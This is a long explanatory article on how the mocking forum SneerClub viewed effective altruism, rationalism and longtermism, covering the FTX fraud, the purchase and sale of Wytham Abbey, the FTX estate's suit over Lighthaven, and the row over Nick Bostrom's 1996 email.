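# SneerClub on effective altruism and longtermism after FTX and the Bostrom email

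## What is SneerClub, and what did it think of effective altruism before 2022's crises?

SneerClub is an online forum whose members mock the rationalists, a movement of bloggers, programmers and AI theorists centred in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the parts of effective altruism close to them. It started on Reddit in the mid-2010s and has also been on awful.systems, a small independent site, since 2023. Nearly everyone there writes under a pseudonym, and much of what they write is jokes. Effective altruism became front-page news in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, because FTX's founder was one of the movement's largest donors. SneerClub was about seven years old by then, and its regulars responded to the crisis with opinions they already held.

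### The people it mocks

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Much of its moral outlook comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in the 1970s that a child dying far away has the same claim on our help as one drowning in a nearby pond. Two organisations put the idea into practice in the late 2000s: GiveWell, whose staff estimate how much good a charity does per dollar, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The classic recommendation was malaria nets, which are cheap and supported by randomised trials, so donors can get a rough estimate of the cost of saving one life. Some members also practise "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. EA money now goes to farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI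 as well as global health.

The rationalists are a movement that grew around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. In his essays, Yudkowsky teaches readers to notice their own biases and to treat their beliefs as probabilities. He also warns that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded in 2000, has spent most of its existence working on that danger. The movement's other famous writer is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was widely read in the 2010s. Rationalists pride themselves on discussing anything, from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to race and IQ, and SneerClub drew much of its early material from these discussions.

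Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists therefore care a great deal about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or its future is permanently ruined. They usually compare projects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that 10^16 people could still live if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million, far more than any purchase of malaria nets could save. Both the number of future people and the reduction in risk are guesses, however, and SneerClub's regulars criticized this long before 2022.

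The three groups have people in common. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made existential risk an academic subject, was writing with Toby Ord by 2004. Ord was working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" before the movement adopted it. In *Reliable Sources*, a long profile sympathetic to both camps, the blogger tracingwoodgrains describes the rationalists as early and enthusiastic participants in EA but not its founders.

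They share donors too. Open Philanthropy, EA's largest grantmaker, spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has funded both malaria nets and AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from Skype, has backed both rationalist and EA projects. A company of his lent $20 million to buy and renovate a Berkeley inn that is now the event campus of Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. A lawyer's filing in the FTX bankruptcy described the planned venue as a retreat centre for effective altruists. Many people who give to GiveWell's charities have never read LessWrong, but the movements are hard to separate at the level of institutions and large donors.

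### The forum

Around 2015, Yudkowsky and LessWrong came up so often on r/badphilosophy, a Reddit forum for laughing at bad philosophy, that some regulars opened a separate forum for posts about them. *Sneer Club*, an entry in the rationalists' own LessWrong Wiki, dates the new forum to 2016, but it also reproduces a sidebar slogan that gives the year as 2015. The name appears to come from a comment in which Yudkowsky complained about "Sneer Clubs" of people who enjoy "getting together and picking on designated targets". He was thinking of the snarky encyclopedia RationalWiki and a Harry Potter fan-fiction site, and he suspected that such clubs attract people with "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). The moderators pasted the whole comment into their sidebar.

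In an early thread about the forum's origins, several contributors said they had once enjoyed LessWrong or Slate Star Codex. One of them said that the typical Slate Star Codex essay was logical and decently sourced but opened with an "obviously true" premise that was not obvious at all, a trick that was easy to spot once readers knew to look for it. Another, a graduate student from a working-class European background, had encountered the movement through a rationalist girlfriend and found its Silicon Valley libertarianism alien. When asked about a shared ideology, one regular said only that nobody there was a Nazi. A Marxist contributor guessed that Marxists were over-represented, though not a majority, because rationalists were more hostile to Marxism than to most other ideologies.

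SneerClub's second home, awful.systems, dates from mid-2023. Thousands of Reddit forums shut down that summer to protest the fees Reddit had begun to charge outside apps, and the timing suggests that this dispute prompted the move. The new site runs on Lemmy, free software that works much like Reddit but lets many independent servers exchange posts. In *now that threads is starting to federate*, its pseudonymous administrator, self, wanted the site to stay small enough to serve "our regulars" and to be inhospitable to bigots. It has stayed small, and its SneerClub section had 969 readers in autumn 2024 and 1,236 in February 2026. The Reddit forum also continues, and is described as "our twin" in the awful.systems sidebar.

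That sidebar also sets the rule for tone: "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." Moderators delete posts by "race scientists" and ban them outright. The declared target is "the TREACLES", an anagram of TESCREAL, the acronym under which the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related creeds. The label lumps all of EA in with the other creeds, which is much cruder than what the regulars tended to write when asked a direct question.

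David Gerard, the forum's best-known contributor, is a Wikipedia administrator, a writer against cryptocurrency and a veteran of RationalWiki. According to tracingwoodgrains, who is openly partisan and considers him a malicious critic, Gerard began posting on LessWrong in 2010, left more than three thousand mostly friendly comments there, and turned against the site around 2014. SneerClub's founders seem to have come from r/badphilosophy, and a user named self runs awful.systems, which suggests that Gerard has a more modest role than the "driving force" some rationalists call him. He does post a lot. In late 2025 his profile on awful.systems listed 164 posts across SneerClub and its sister forum TechTakes, and many of them linked to his own articles on the AI industry.

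### A newcomer asks what the place is for

In January 2022, ten months before FTX fell, a Reddit user searched for "effective altruism" to learn what it was and found SneerClub. After ten minutes of browsing, the user was "completely confused" and asked what the forum was about. The first full answer was that its members follow and mock the bad philosophy, science and politics of people who call themselves rationalists. Another regular added that "effective altruism" was a buzzword among such people, and that anyone curious about EA itself should probably look elsewhere.

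A commenter replied more carefully that rationalists talk about EA constantly but did not create it and do not own it, and that a newcomer could go straight to Singer and GiveWell and see the difference. The commenter thought that working out which charities do the most measurable good per dollar right now is "probably a decent thing to do", as long as you remember the limits of what can be measured. But once the money goes to think tanks that imagine solutions to problems that do not exist yet, the commenter wrote, "you're probably in charlatan land".

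Others in the thread made a similar distinction. One had first encountered EA through people who took animal rights seriously, had seen no rationalists in those circles, and thought that EA away from the message boards deserved no more suspicion than any other public-spirited enterprise. This commenter was infuriated by people who called AI the great issue of the age but treated climate change and inequality as small problems that a little economic growth would solve. Another regretted that "the better side of EA" was suffering as the movement turned towards AI, and urged members who disliked the turn to push back from inside. This advice suggests that the commenter did not think the whole of EA was a fraud.

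The fullest exchange began when a reader considering a career in AI safety or animal welfare asked why existential-risk work should count as charlatanry. A regular answered at length and without mockery, arguing chiefly that nobody can derive the probabilities involved from evidence, and advised working on problems that are known to exist. By then the reader had searched the forum and concluded that many people there did not think the core ideas of EA were bad, but distrusted a fringe that used the label to steer money to its own projects. By the end the reader was leaning towards global health or animal welfare. Although the forum had a rule against debate, the exchange was civil and fairly persuasive, and it suggests that the distrust of AI risk rested on reasons as well as on dislike of the people who promoted the idea.

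Not everyone agreed. One participant defended spending on AI safety, arguing that the questions the regulars called unanswerable would stay unanswered unless someone paid experts to study them. Another dismissed EA altogether as "neither altruistic, nor effective" and linked to RationalWiki's article about it.

Gerard had started that article in April 2014, and in it he criticized the charitable half of EA, which the other regulars were prepared to respect. As tracingwoodgrains quotes it, Gerard described effective altruists as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other on what wonderful human beings they are" while they worked in harmful jobs and chose their charities carefully. He also accused the movement of promoting charity as a substitute for government action. Both charges apply to earning to give, even for a banker who buys malaria nets, and neither depends on AI or the far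 future. SneerClub therefore had two criticisms of EA before 2022. The more common one was that rationalists had attached a speculative cause to a decent charitable movement. The harsher one, from the left, was that the charitable movement had always been a way for the rich to excuse themselves.

The common view was better as advice to donors than as history. In June 2025 a regular on awful.systems objected to the story that EA began by buying bed nets and later drifted into AI, and posted a long extract from a scholarly account that contradicts it. Besides Ord's early work with Bostrom, the extract cites Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and presented himself in the press as a campaigner against global poverty while writing a dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future. Some regulars have gone further. In the comments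 under lurker's post of February 2026, CinnasVerses described EA as a movement that formed around Yudkowsky's mailing lists and blogs. That is an exaggeration, because Yudkowsky contributed nothing to Singer's argument or GiveWell's method. But it shows how much a regular's view could differ from the January 2022 position that the rationalists neither created nor owned EA.

### How far to trust the threads

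A visitor to the January 2022 thread called the forum a "circlejerk" that offered anecdotes and insults instead of data. The regulars hardly disputed this. One said that people who look for serious essays on a forum for joke posts will be disappointed, and others listed threads in which members with real expertise had discussed physics or literature. They objected more to the idea that the forum had a position. "What makes you think the subscribers here share any meaningful mutual belief?" one asked. Another explained that members disagreed with each other and cared less about who was right than about what a given person was right about. The example was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom the forum has mocked for years. Several commenters called him first-rate in his own field and unreliable outside it. The distinction may not have comforted Aaronson, who in *De-sneering my life* counts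 reading the forum among his self-destructive habits and says he quit "cold turkey" after its own members had begged him to stop.

These threads are good evidence of what some people thought at a given moment, but not of how many thought it. The contributors were self-selected, and one of them remarked in the early thread on the forum's origins that any group that exists to make fun of others will attract a surplus of people who are hostile by temperament. They wrote to amuse one another, so an exaggeration may be a joke, a conviction or both. Because commenters used pseudonyms, readers can't tell whether someone who claims inside knowledge of EA has any. Only part of the Reddit record survives in the archive on awful.systems, so the absence of a thread on some subject proves very little.

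Gerard and Torres both publish long criticisms of EA and longtermism under their own names, and SneerClub's regulars often link to such pieces with approval. Signed essays should still be treated separately, because that approval doesn't make an author's argument the forum's position. Gerard and Torres are not a united group either. Tracingwoodgrains found that Gerard once deleted Torres's Wikipedia biography and then removed mentions of Torres from another article as "spam promotion".

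## How did SneerClub explain FTX and Wytham Abbey?

Sam Bankman-Fried came to cryptocurrency through effective altruism. As a student at MIT, he met William MacAskill, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, and took MacAskill's advice to earn to give. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019. By 2022, FTX's charitable arm had a Future Fund for longtermist projects, and MacAskill was on its team.

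On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported how far Alameda's finances depended on FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which Bankman-Fried had moved to Alameda, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, and in September he petitioned the Supreme Court. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the petition was still pending in late October, with the government's response due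 on 16 November. The bankruptcy estate's payouts on approved claims have reached 105 per cent for the main classes of customers and 120 per cent for a separate class of "convenience claims". But the estate valued the claims at the dollar prices of November 2022, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

### The deleted profile

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in FTX, published a long, adoring profile of Bankman-Fried in September 2022. On 9 November it added a notice about a "liquidity crunch" and soon afterwards took the page down. Somebody had already posted the link to SneerClub under the title *A cringey spotlight on a very soon to be very disgraced EA/rationalist/Buttcoiner*.

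The commenters mostly enjoyed the profile's prose. The original poster picked out a passage in which Bankman-Fried plays League of Legends while answering Sequoia's questions. Another commenter copied out a paragraph "for posterity" because it gave "Ethical behavior" as FTX's competitive advantage over other crypto companies. When the profile disappeared, a commenter wrote, "Oh my god they full on deleted the profile, gorgeous".

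In this thread, SneerClub's regulars said little about effective altruism. One, who admitted to a bias against cryptocurrency, compared a partnership with FTX to one with Betamax. Another pointed out that "Buttcoiner" is the name for crypto's critics, so the title had the meaning backwards. The only joke about rationalism was about the profile's author, who called "prior" a term of art and then skipped the mathematics. The archive has few threads from those weeks, and this one shows only that some regulars found FTX funny as a crypto failure. The best source for an explanation of the failure is David Gerard, who wrote about it under his own name.

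### Gerard's two accounts

In social media posts that November, Gerard explained EA as a series of steps, and he agreed with the first two. The first is that some charities do more good than others, so people should give to the better ones. The second is that people in rich countries can afford to give more than they do. In his account, EA then ranks every charitable project in the world on one numerical scale. The top rank goes to work against unfriendly AI, for which the people doing the ranking "just happen to have a charity".

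He also called EA "three or four movements in a trenchcoat". He wrote that some of them do good work, and that effective altruists are "desperately sincere" and probably make more good things happen than would happen otherwise. Others are "AI cultists", and he placed the leaders of FTX and Alameda firmly among them. He thought the rest of EA had trouble breaking away from this wing because it had given the movement its name and still did much of its organising. He saw the crash as a chance to break away, since so many ordinary EA projects had been "screwed over too".

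Gerard's account was much kinder to EA than his 2014 RationalWiki article, and close to what the regulars had told the newcomer in January 2022. But it explained little about the fraud, because Gerard identified the faction Bankman-Fried belonged to without saying what it had to do with the crime. Bankman-Fried did favour longtermist causes, but a belief about AI doesn't imply that anyone should move customers' deposits to a trading firm.

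In his February 2023 essay *Ineffective altruism*, Gerard wrote that the relationship between FTX and EA is "most usefully viewed as affinity fraud", in which a swindler wins trust by belonging to the victims' own group. Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had worked hard to promote FTX to effective altruists. By 2021 one member of the movement was warning that its funding leaned heavily on Facebook and FTX. When FTX failed, many programmes lost their money overnight, and Gerard concluded that the sincere people in EA "were cheated as badly" as any FTX creditor.

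He also correctly predicted that the bankruptcy estate would try to recover donations the charities had already spent. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several central EA projects, later paid the estate $26.8 million.

### Affinity fraud or a bad philosophy of betting?

The victims of affinity fraud are usually members of a church or ethnic community who hand their savings to one of their own. FTX fits that pattern only in part. Some effective altruists did keep money on the exchange or invest in it, but most of the $8 billion belonged to customers who knew nothing about effective altruism and came because of Super Bowl advertisements and celebrity endorsements. EA organisations had mostly received money from FTX. They lost promised grants, a good deal of reputation and, after the clawbacks, some cash. That harm was serious, but customers who lost their life savings were hurt more,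 so "as badly" is too strong.

The idea explains somewhat better why the movement trusted him. A donor who had taken the earning-to-give advice and talked about expected value the way everyone else did was unlikely to face hard questions from people who had given him that advice. The label also doesn't require that he was pretending, since a sincere member of a group can defraud it. Gerard himself called Bankman-Fried and Ellison active participants in the rationalist subculture.

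But if Bankman-Fried was sincere, his beliefs may have helped cause the fraud, and the best evidence for this is something he said himself. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats about the setup.

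Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a person who maximises expected value should always play again. After *n* rounds, the expected value is 1.02^*n* times the original, and the chance that anything is left is 0.51^*n*. After ten rounds, the expected gain is 22 per cent, but the chance of survival is about one in 840. All the expected value comes from that one case, which contains 1,024 Earths. A gambler who wanted steady long-run growth would follow the mathematician John Kelly's rule and stake 2 × 0.51 − 1, or 2 per cent, of the total on each toss.

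Most people wouldn't bet everything they own on such a coin, because a second million dollars is worth less to them than the first. Bankman-Fried thought donors were different. If the thousandth bed net saves about as many lives as the first, a donor should be indifferent to risk and maximise the expected total. Something like this was a respectable argument in EA. It holds for a small donor, whose ruin hardly affects a cause, but it weakens as the donor grows, because a movement that depends on one fortune loses more if that fortune disappears than it gains if it doubles.

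Ellison's testimony connects Bankman-Fried's philosophy to his conduct. She said at the trial that he considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. She was a cooperating witness who hoped for a lighter sentence, and she got two years, but her account agrees with what he had told Cowen before anyone suspected him.

There are also reasons to doubt that utilitarianism did much to cause the fraud at FTX. Celsius, a crypto lender whose founder later pleaded guilty to fraud, collapsed in the same year, and utilitarianism played no part in that. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" for real estate, political contributions and investments, and buying real estate is an unlikely way to maximise utility. The bet that Cowen described also involves no deceit, whereas FTX's customers had been told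 their money was safe. An honest utilitarian calculation would have had to include those customers' potential losses.

The court also addressed a version of the gambler's argument. Bankman-Fried complained that the trial judge had kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would have been repaid in time. Katersky reports in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) that the judges answered that the fraud was complete once he moved the money to Alameda, however firmly he expected to return it.

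Gerard seems to have believed both explanations. The essay in which he presents EA as the victim ends with a section on "doing bad to do good", where he remarks that every atrocity in history had a greater good to justify it. The two explanations are compatible. Affinity explains why effective altruists did not look harder at Bankman-Fried, and his attitude to risk probably made him more willing to gamble. We can only guess how much more, because a man who steals from his customers may justify it with whatever philosophy is available. *Sadly FTX*, a long post on the EA Forum, listed what the affair implies about utilitarianism, if anything, among its open questions, and the trial did not fully answer it.

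### What EA's leaders could have known

Effective altruists had two main replies to their critics. One was that professional investors with far more access to FTX had also missed the fraud, as Sequoia's profile illustrates. The other was that leading members condemned it at once. Robert Wiblin, of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, posted *My reaction to FTX* on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Wiblin (2022) said he was appalled and wrote, "Making risky trades with depositors' funds without telling them is grossly immoral." The Future Fund's staff, including MacAskill, had already resigned together in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, a statement signed by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues.

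The condemnations were quick and look sincere, but they addressed a charge that few people were making. The more awkward question was whether anyone had been warned. A commenter on the resignation statement raised Kerry Vaughan's claim that Bankman-Fried had behaved very unethically years before and that the movement had covered for him. Vaughan joined the thread to make the claim more precise, and denied accusing EA's leaders or the fund's team of having known. *Ineffective altruism* cites a Semafor report that the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism looked into allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices at Alameda as early as 2018 and took no action.

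These warnings weaken the comparison with Sequoia, because EA's trustees had more than a pitch to judge Bankman-Fried by. They had received complaints about him, apparently from people who had seen him at work. The complaints concerned Alameda a year before FTX existed, so they can't have covered the theft of FTX deposits. An independent investigation later found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud. That finding is compatible with the 2018 story, since the complaints could have been good reason to keep a donor at a distance without revealing a crime. The trustees had reason to be wary and stayed close to him anyway, which is roughly what the affinity fraud theory predicts.

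### The manor house

Wytham Abbey is a manor house near Oxford that dates from 1480. The charity now called Effective Ventures bought it in April 2022 as a venue for conferences and workshops. A *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill mentioned the purchase that August, but the row began only in early December, when Émile Torres tweeted about it shortly after FTX collapsed. One EA Forum member thought Torres was unfair to the movement but conceded that Torres had a point, and asked why the charity had bought the house.

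Defenders of the purchase often argued that the house was also an investment, because the charity could always sell it again. SneerClub's regulars remembered this when Wytham came up for sale two years later at £15 million. Coll posted the news on awful.systems, noting that the purchase price was equivalent to £16.2 million after inflation, and added a reply from the EA Forum. Its author argued that the charity had not necessarily lost a million pounds, since the organisers of many events there would otherwise have had to rent rooms and beds elsewhere. The author added that a single EA Global conference costs roughly a million.

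A regular, froztbyte, called the reply "a work of art". Others wondered what "effective accounting" would look like, and someone suggested double-entry bookkeeping at high-school level. The joke is a little unfair, because a charity that buys a building and hosts events in it does save on rent, and an accountant would count the saving. But nobody in the exchange had a figure for it, even though the defence came from a movement that prides itself on having such figures.

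This argument became harder to make after Wytham Abbey was sold. Effective Ventures had paid about £14.9 million for it, and the reported sale price is £5.95 million. Posts on the EA Forum disagree about the sale price and date, so the figure is provisional until someone produces the Land Registry entry. If it is right, the loss was about £8.95 million, or 60 per cent of the purchase price, before inflation and upkeep.

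Venue savings could cover a shortfall of £1 million over two years. To cover £9 million, they would have to equal the entire cost of about nine EA Global conferences, which are much larger than workshops at a manor house. Even a resale at the full price would not have made the house free, because the charity gave up about £600,000 a year in interest, assuming a 4 per cent return on £14.9 million. The regulars who laughed at the word "investment" were right about this purchase, though the asking price they were laughing at turned out to be far too high.

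Gerard was less careful about who paid. In *Ineffective altruism* he wrote that EA's leaders "spent the FTX money on a castle or two", beside a photograph of Wytham. Most of the money for Wytham came from Open Philanthropy, not FTX. Gerard cited a report by iRozhlas, the news site of Czech public radio, for the second castle. Whatever part FTX played in that purchase, if any, he was wrong about Wytham. The error matters because it ties a questionable purchase to a crime. Wytham was a poor use of charitable money, but the donors were entitled to give it.

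### Who owns Lighthaven?

FTX money did go to Lightcone, which runs the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley. In 2024 the FTX estate sued Lightcone and its legal parent, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), to recover about $5 million. SneerClub learned of the suit that June from a *Guardian* story, which a regular shared under the newspaper's headline, *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*. The regular commented that "all of Sneerclub's favorite people were involved".

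The estate's lawyers alleged that FTX's foundation wired two $500,000 payments to a title company in July and August 2022 as a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. They called this a loan and said FTX's records showed no repayment. They also listed a $1.5 million grant to Lightcone in October, and alleged "upon information and belief" that a material part of it had gone into buying and renovating the hotel. Lawyers use that phrase for things they suspect and hope to prove later. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* adds the complaint that CFAR ignored the estate's letters for months.

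Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, denied that any FTX money had bought Lighthaven. He said on the EA Forum that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it before FTX collapsed, mostly on an office, LessWrong and a forum for AI research. He said the $1 million deposit had never belonged to Lightcone and was still with the title company because nobody was left at FTX to collect it. That is plausible, since the sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy. If he is right, the two sides disagreed less than the headlines implied, since FTX's deposit helped secure the deal but never became part of the price.

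Habryka's defence of Lightcone's conduct afterwards is weaker. The estate turned down his offer of somewhere between $700,000 and $900,000. He admitted leaving some of its letters unanswered on lawyers' advice, and came to think this was a mistake. Another commenter observed that the charity had at least got some good out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing. Effective Ventures, by contrast, had paid over as much as it received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone eventually settled, with help from Jaan Tallinn.

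In April 2026 a regular on awful.systems returned to the court papers to work out who owned Lighthaven. CFAR had been telling the tax authorities that it did, while Habryka had told supporters that a company of Tallinn's held all the equity. The regular found the likely answer in the estate's filing. Slimrock, the Singapore company through which Tallinn had lent the $20 million, held a deed of trust over the property, which works much like a mortgage, so Slimrock can take the building if Lightcone stops paying. This part of the post is well supported and resolves most of the apparent contradiction. CFAR could be the owner on paper while the debt was about as large as the building's value, leaving little or no equity for anyone but the lender.

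The regular then offered what they called a hypothesis. They argued that donors to Lightcone are in effect paying Slimrock, so Tallinn may be collecting tax deductions for gifts to a charity whose largest single expense is repaying him. One reader found this "so evil and so genius" that they were surprised more rich people did not do it.

Lightcone's accounts support only a small part of it. The interest is about $1 million a year, or 5 per cent of the loan, and makes up roughly a fifth of the organisation's spending. In 2025 Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run, including interest, and earned $3.2 million from rentals. Donors covered the remaining $400,000, as well as $1 million of interest deferred from 2024.

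The tax scheme has a more basic problem. Suppose Tallinn gave $1 million, deducted it, and received the same $1 million back as interest. The interest would be taxable income, so at the same tax rate the deduction and the tax would cancel out. He would gain only if the deduction were worth more than the tax on the interest, for instance because a Singapore company paid less tax. Tallinn is Estonian, and the post contains no evidence that he claims American deductions at all. Its author seemed to sense the difficulty, and told the admiring reader that Tallinn's side of the business was probably "completely legal" and that it would help to hear from somebody who understood the finances of the rich.

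## What did it make of the Bostrom email and the abuse allegations?

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, effective altruists were arguing about an email that Nick Bostrom wrote as a student in 1996. TIME and Bloomberg then published women's accounts of sexual misconduct in EA and rationalist circles. Many critics, including SneerClub's regulars, took both scandals as evidence about the whole movement. But the regulars had been suspicious of the rationalists' interest in race and IQ long before anyone found the email.

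### The email and the apology

Bostrom was 23 when he sent the email to the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. The discussion was about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked blunt statements, the more repugnant the better, provided they were correct. His example was that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he thought was true. He added that he didn't dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly, and that he was going by what he had read about average IQ and might be wrong about the facts. Then he wrote out a racial slur to show what he thought most people would hear in such a sentence. He says he apologised within 24 hours.

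Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Émile Torres found the email in the list's archive. Bostrom learned that somebody was about to publish it and published it himself first, on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message "disgusting" and the slur "repulsive", and said the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now".

It is less clear whether he had stopped believing the claim about race or had only stopped making it. In 1996 he had said outright that he believed it, so "then" is hard to take literally. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* noted that he did not explicitly apologise for what he had said about IQ. He wrote instead that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care sometimes leads to "disparities in skills and cognitive capacity",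 and called this a moral travesty. He left it to people who knew more about the subject to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics as most people understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement.

### How effective altruists divided

Almost everybody in EA condemned the email, so the argument was about the apology. In *Linkpost*, the first EA Forum thread on the subject, one reader thought the apology contained a dog-whistle and another thought it "seems reasonable". The clearest criticism was titotal's *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* (2023), which argued that readers should judge an apology by how well it apologises, not by the accuracy of its scientific claims. By that standard, titotal thought Bostrom's was one of the worst apologies they had ever seen.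 The text supports this view, because Bostrom complains about people digging through archives and predicts "smear campaigns" before he says he is sorry. Somebody with the username titotal also posts on SneerClub.

Defenders of the apology mostly valued its honesty. A Nigerian commenter living in Britain said the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, since he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views. Others feared that punishing tactlessness would drive away autistic members. An autistic member answered that discussions of race and IQ made him feel sick and anxious rather than welcome. He also pointed out that Bostrom had known he was breaking a taboo.

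On the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page, Habiba Banu's criticism of the apology has 231 points and Cinera's defence of it has 156. These scores are poor evidence that more members agreed with the critics, because the moderators reported that people were creating new accounts to vote and comment.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, posted a one-paragraph statement that described the equal worth of all people as EA's core belief and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected that EA had no such core belief. He pointed out that many health economists give more weight to saving the young than the old, and that many effective altruists think animals or digital minds may count for more or less than people do. Other members replied that CEA obviously meant impartiality, the idea that one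 person's wellbeing matters as much as another's wherever they live. They were right about the meaning, since the statement linked to an explanation in those terms.

Some members were angrier about what they saw as disloyalty, and one accused CEA of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague". A leader at CEA later apologised for posting a quote drafted for journalists on the forum, but was glad that CEA had said something. Another member blamed much of EA's reputational trouble on its closeness to the rationalists. SneerClub's regulars had told the newcomer much the same thing a year earlier.

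### "Old friends from the mailing lists"

No January 2023 thread about the Bostrom email has turned up in the r/SneerClub archive, so the regulars' first reaction is unknown. An older thread, *Off to see the Wizards*, gives some idea of what they already believed. It discusses an analysis of how 44 people on the far right had been radicalised. One of them had gone from LessWrong to Slate Star Codex and then to Steve Sailer, a blogger who writes about race and IQ.

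The person who posted the analysis admitted the sample was small. They suspected that casual references to genes on Slate Star Codex, most of them harmless on their own, led some readers towards "human biodiversity", a polite name for the theory that races differ in inborn ability. They also thought that most readers, thankfully, were never drawn to it. When a visitor scoffed at the idea that one case proved the blog evil, regulars denied having said so, and one recommended an essay from the blog.

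The visitor had a point about the evidence. One case out of 44 shows that somebody took this route, but the analysis covered only people who ended up on the far right. Even if twenty of them had read Slate Star Codex, we would not know what share of its readers became Nazis.

David Gerard made a broader charge in *Ineffective altruism* in February 2023, describing EA as "just a little too tolerant of weird scientific racists and eugenicists" if they had money or were "old friends from the mailing lists". He didn't name Bostrom, but the description fits. Anders Sandberg, who posted Bostrom's apology on Twitter for him, had also belonged to the Extropians and had worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute since 2006.

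SneerClub came closest to judging the email itself in 2024, when a regular named jax mocked users of the technology forum Hacker News who apparently thought the full context helped Bostrom. The context does help a little with the slur, which he attributed to an imagined listener. But it doesn't help with the claim about intelligence, because he says there that he believes it.

### What one email can prove

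Torres drew the broadest conclusion, calling longtermism "eugenics on steroids" in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* and saying the email had come as no surprise. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* gives further evidence of a connection to eugenics. It notes that Bostrom once listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children and make the species "less brainy".

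The passage shows that Bostrom's interest in inherited intelligence outlasted the mailing list. But he also wrote that the trend might not hold, or that genetic engineering might cancel it out, so he hardly treated it as urgent. The basic longtermist argument needs no premise about IQ, so someone who thinks Bostrom was wrong about race can still accept it. The email is about something else, so to show that longtermism is a form of eugenics, Torres would have to find a eugenic assumption in the argument itself.

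*Does it matter that some EAs think black people are stupider*, an EA Forum post written during the row, said that many effective altruists agreed with Bostrom. A commenter answered that there was no representative survey, that most of the people the post linked to had barely posted on the forum before, and that racists often flood such discussions from outside. The commenter suggested replacing "many EAs" with "some commenters on the EA Forum", which is about as much as the evidence supported.

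*Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email*, by another EA Forum member, was about temperament. Its author found the email sad because it had a "missing mood", in that Bostrom seemed to enjoy saying something that would be terrible if true. The author thought EA appeals to people with an "edgelord" streak, who like to shock. That would explain why such remarks turn up in EA circles even if few members believe them.

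Gerard's charge of tolerance is easier to support than either of the larger claims, because it is about how people treat colleagues with such views. CEA's condemnation is evidence against the charge, though the anger at CEA partly supports it. So does the *Guardian* story about Lighthaven that SneerClub shared in June 2024. Besides covering the FTX lawsuit, the story reported that the venue had just hosted Manifest, a forecasting conference whose advertised guests included the author of a paper called *Defending Eugenics*. But Manifest's organisers came from a prediction-market company and its venue belonged to the rationalists, so the story is better evidence about the rationalist end of the movement than about people who give to malaria charities.

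### Oxford closes the institute

In January 2023 Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and suspended Bostrom while it investigated. That August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024.

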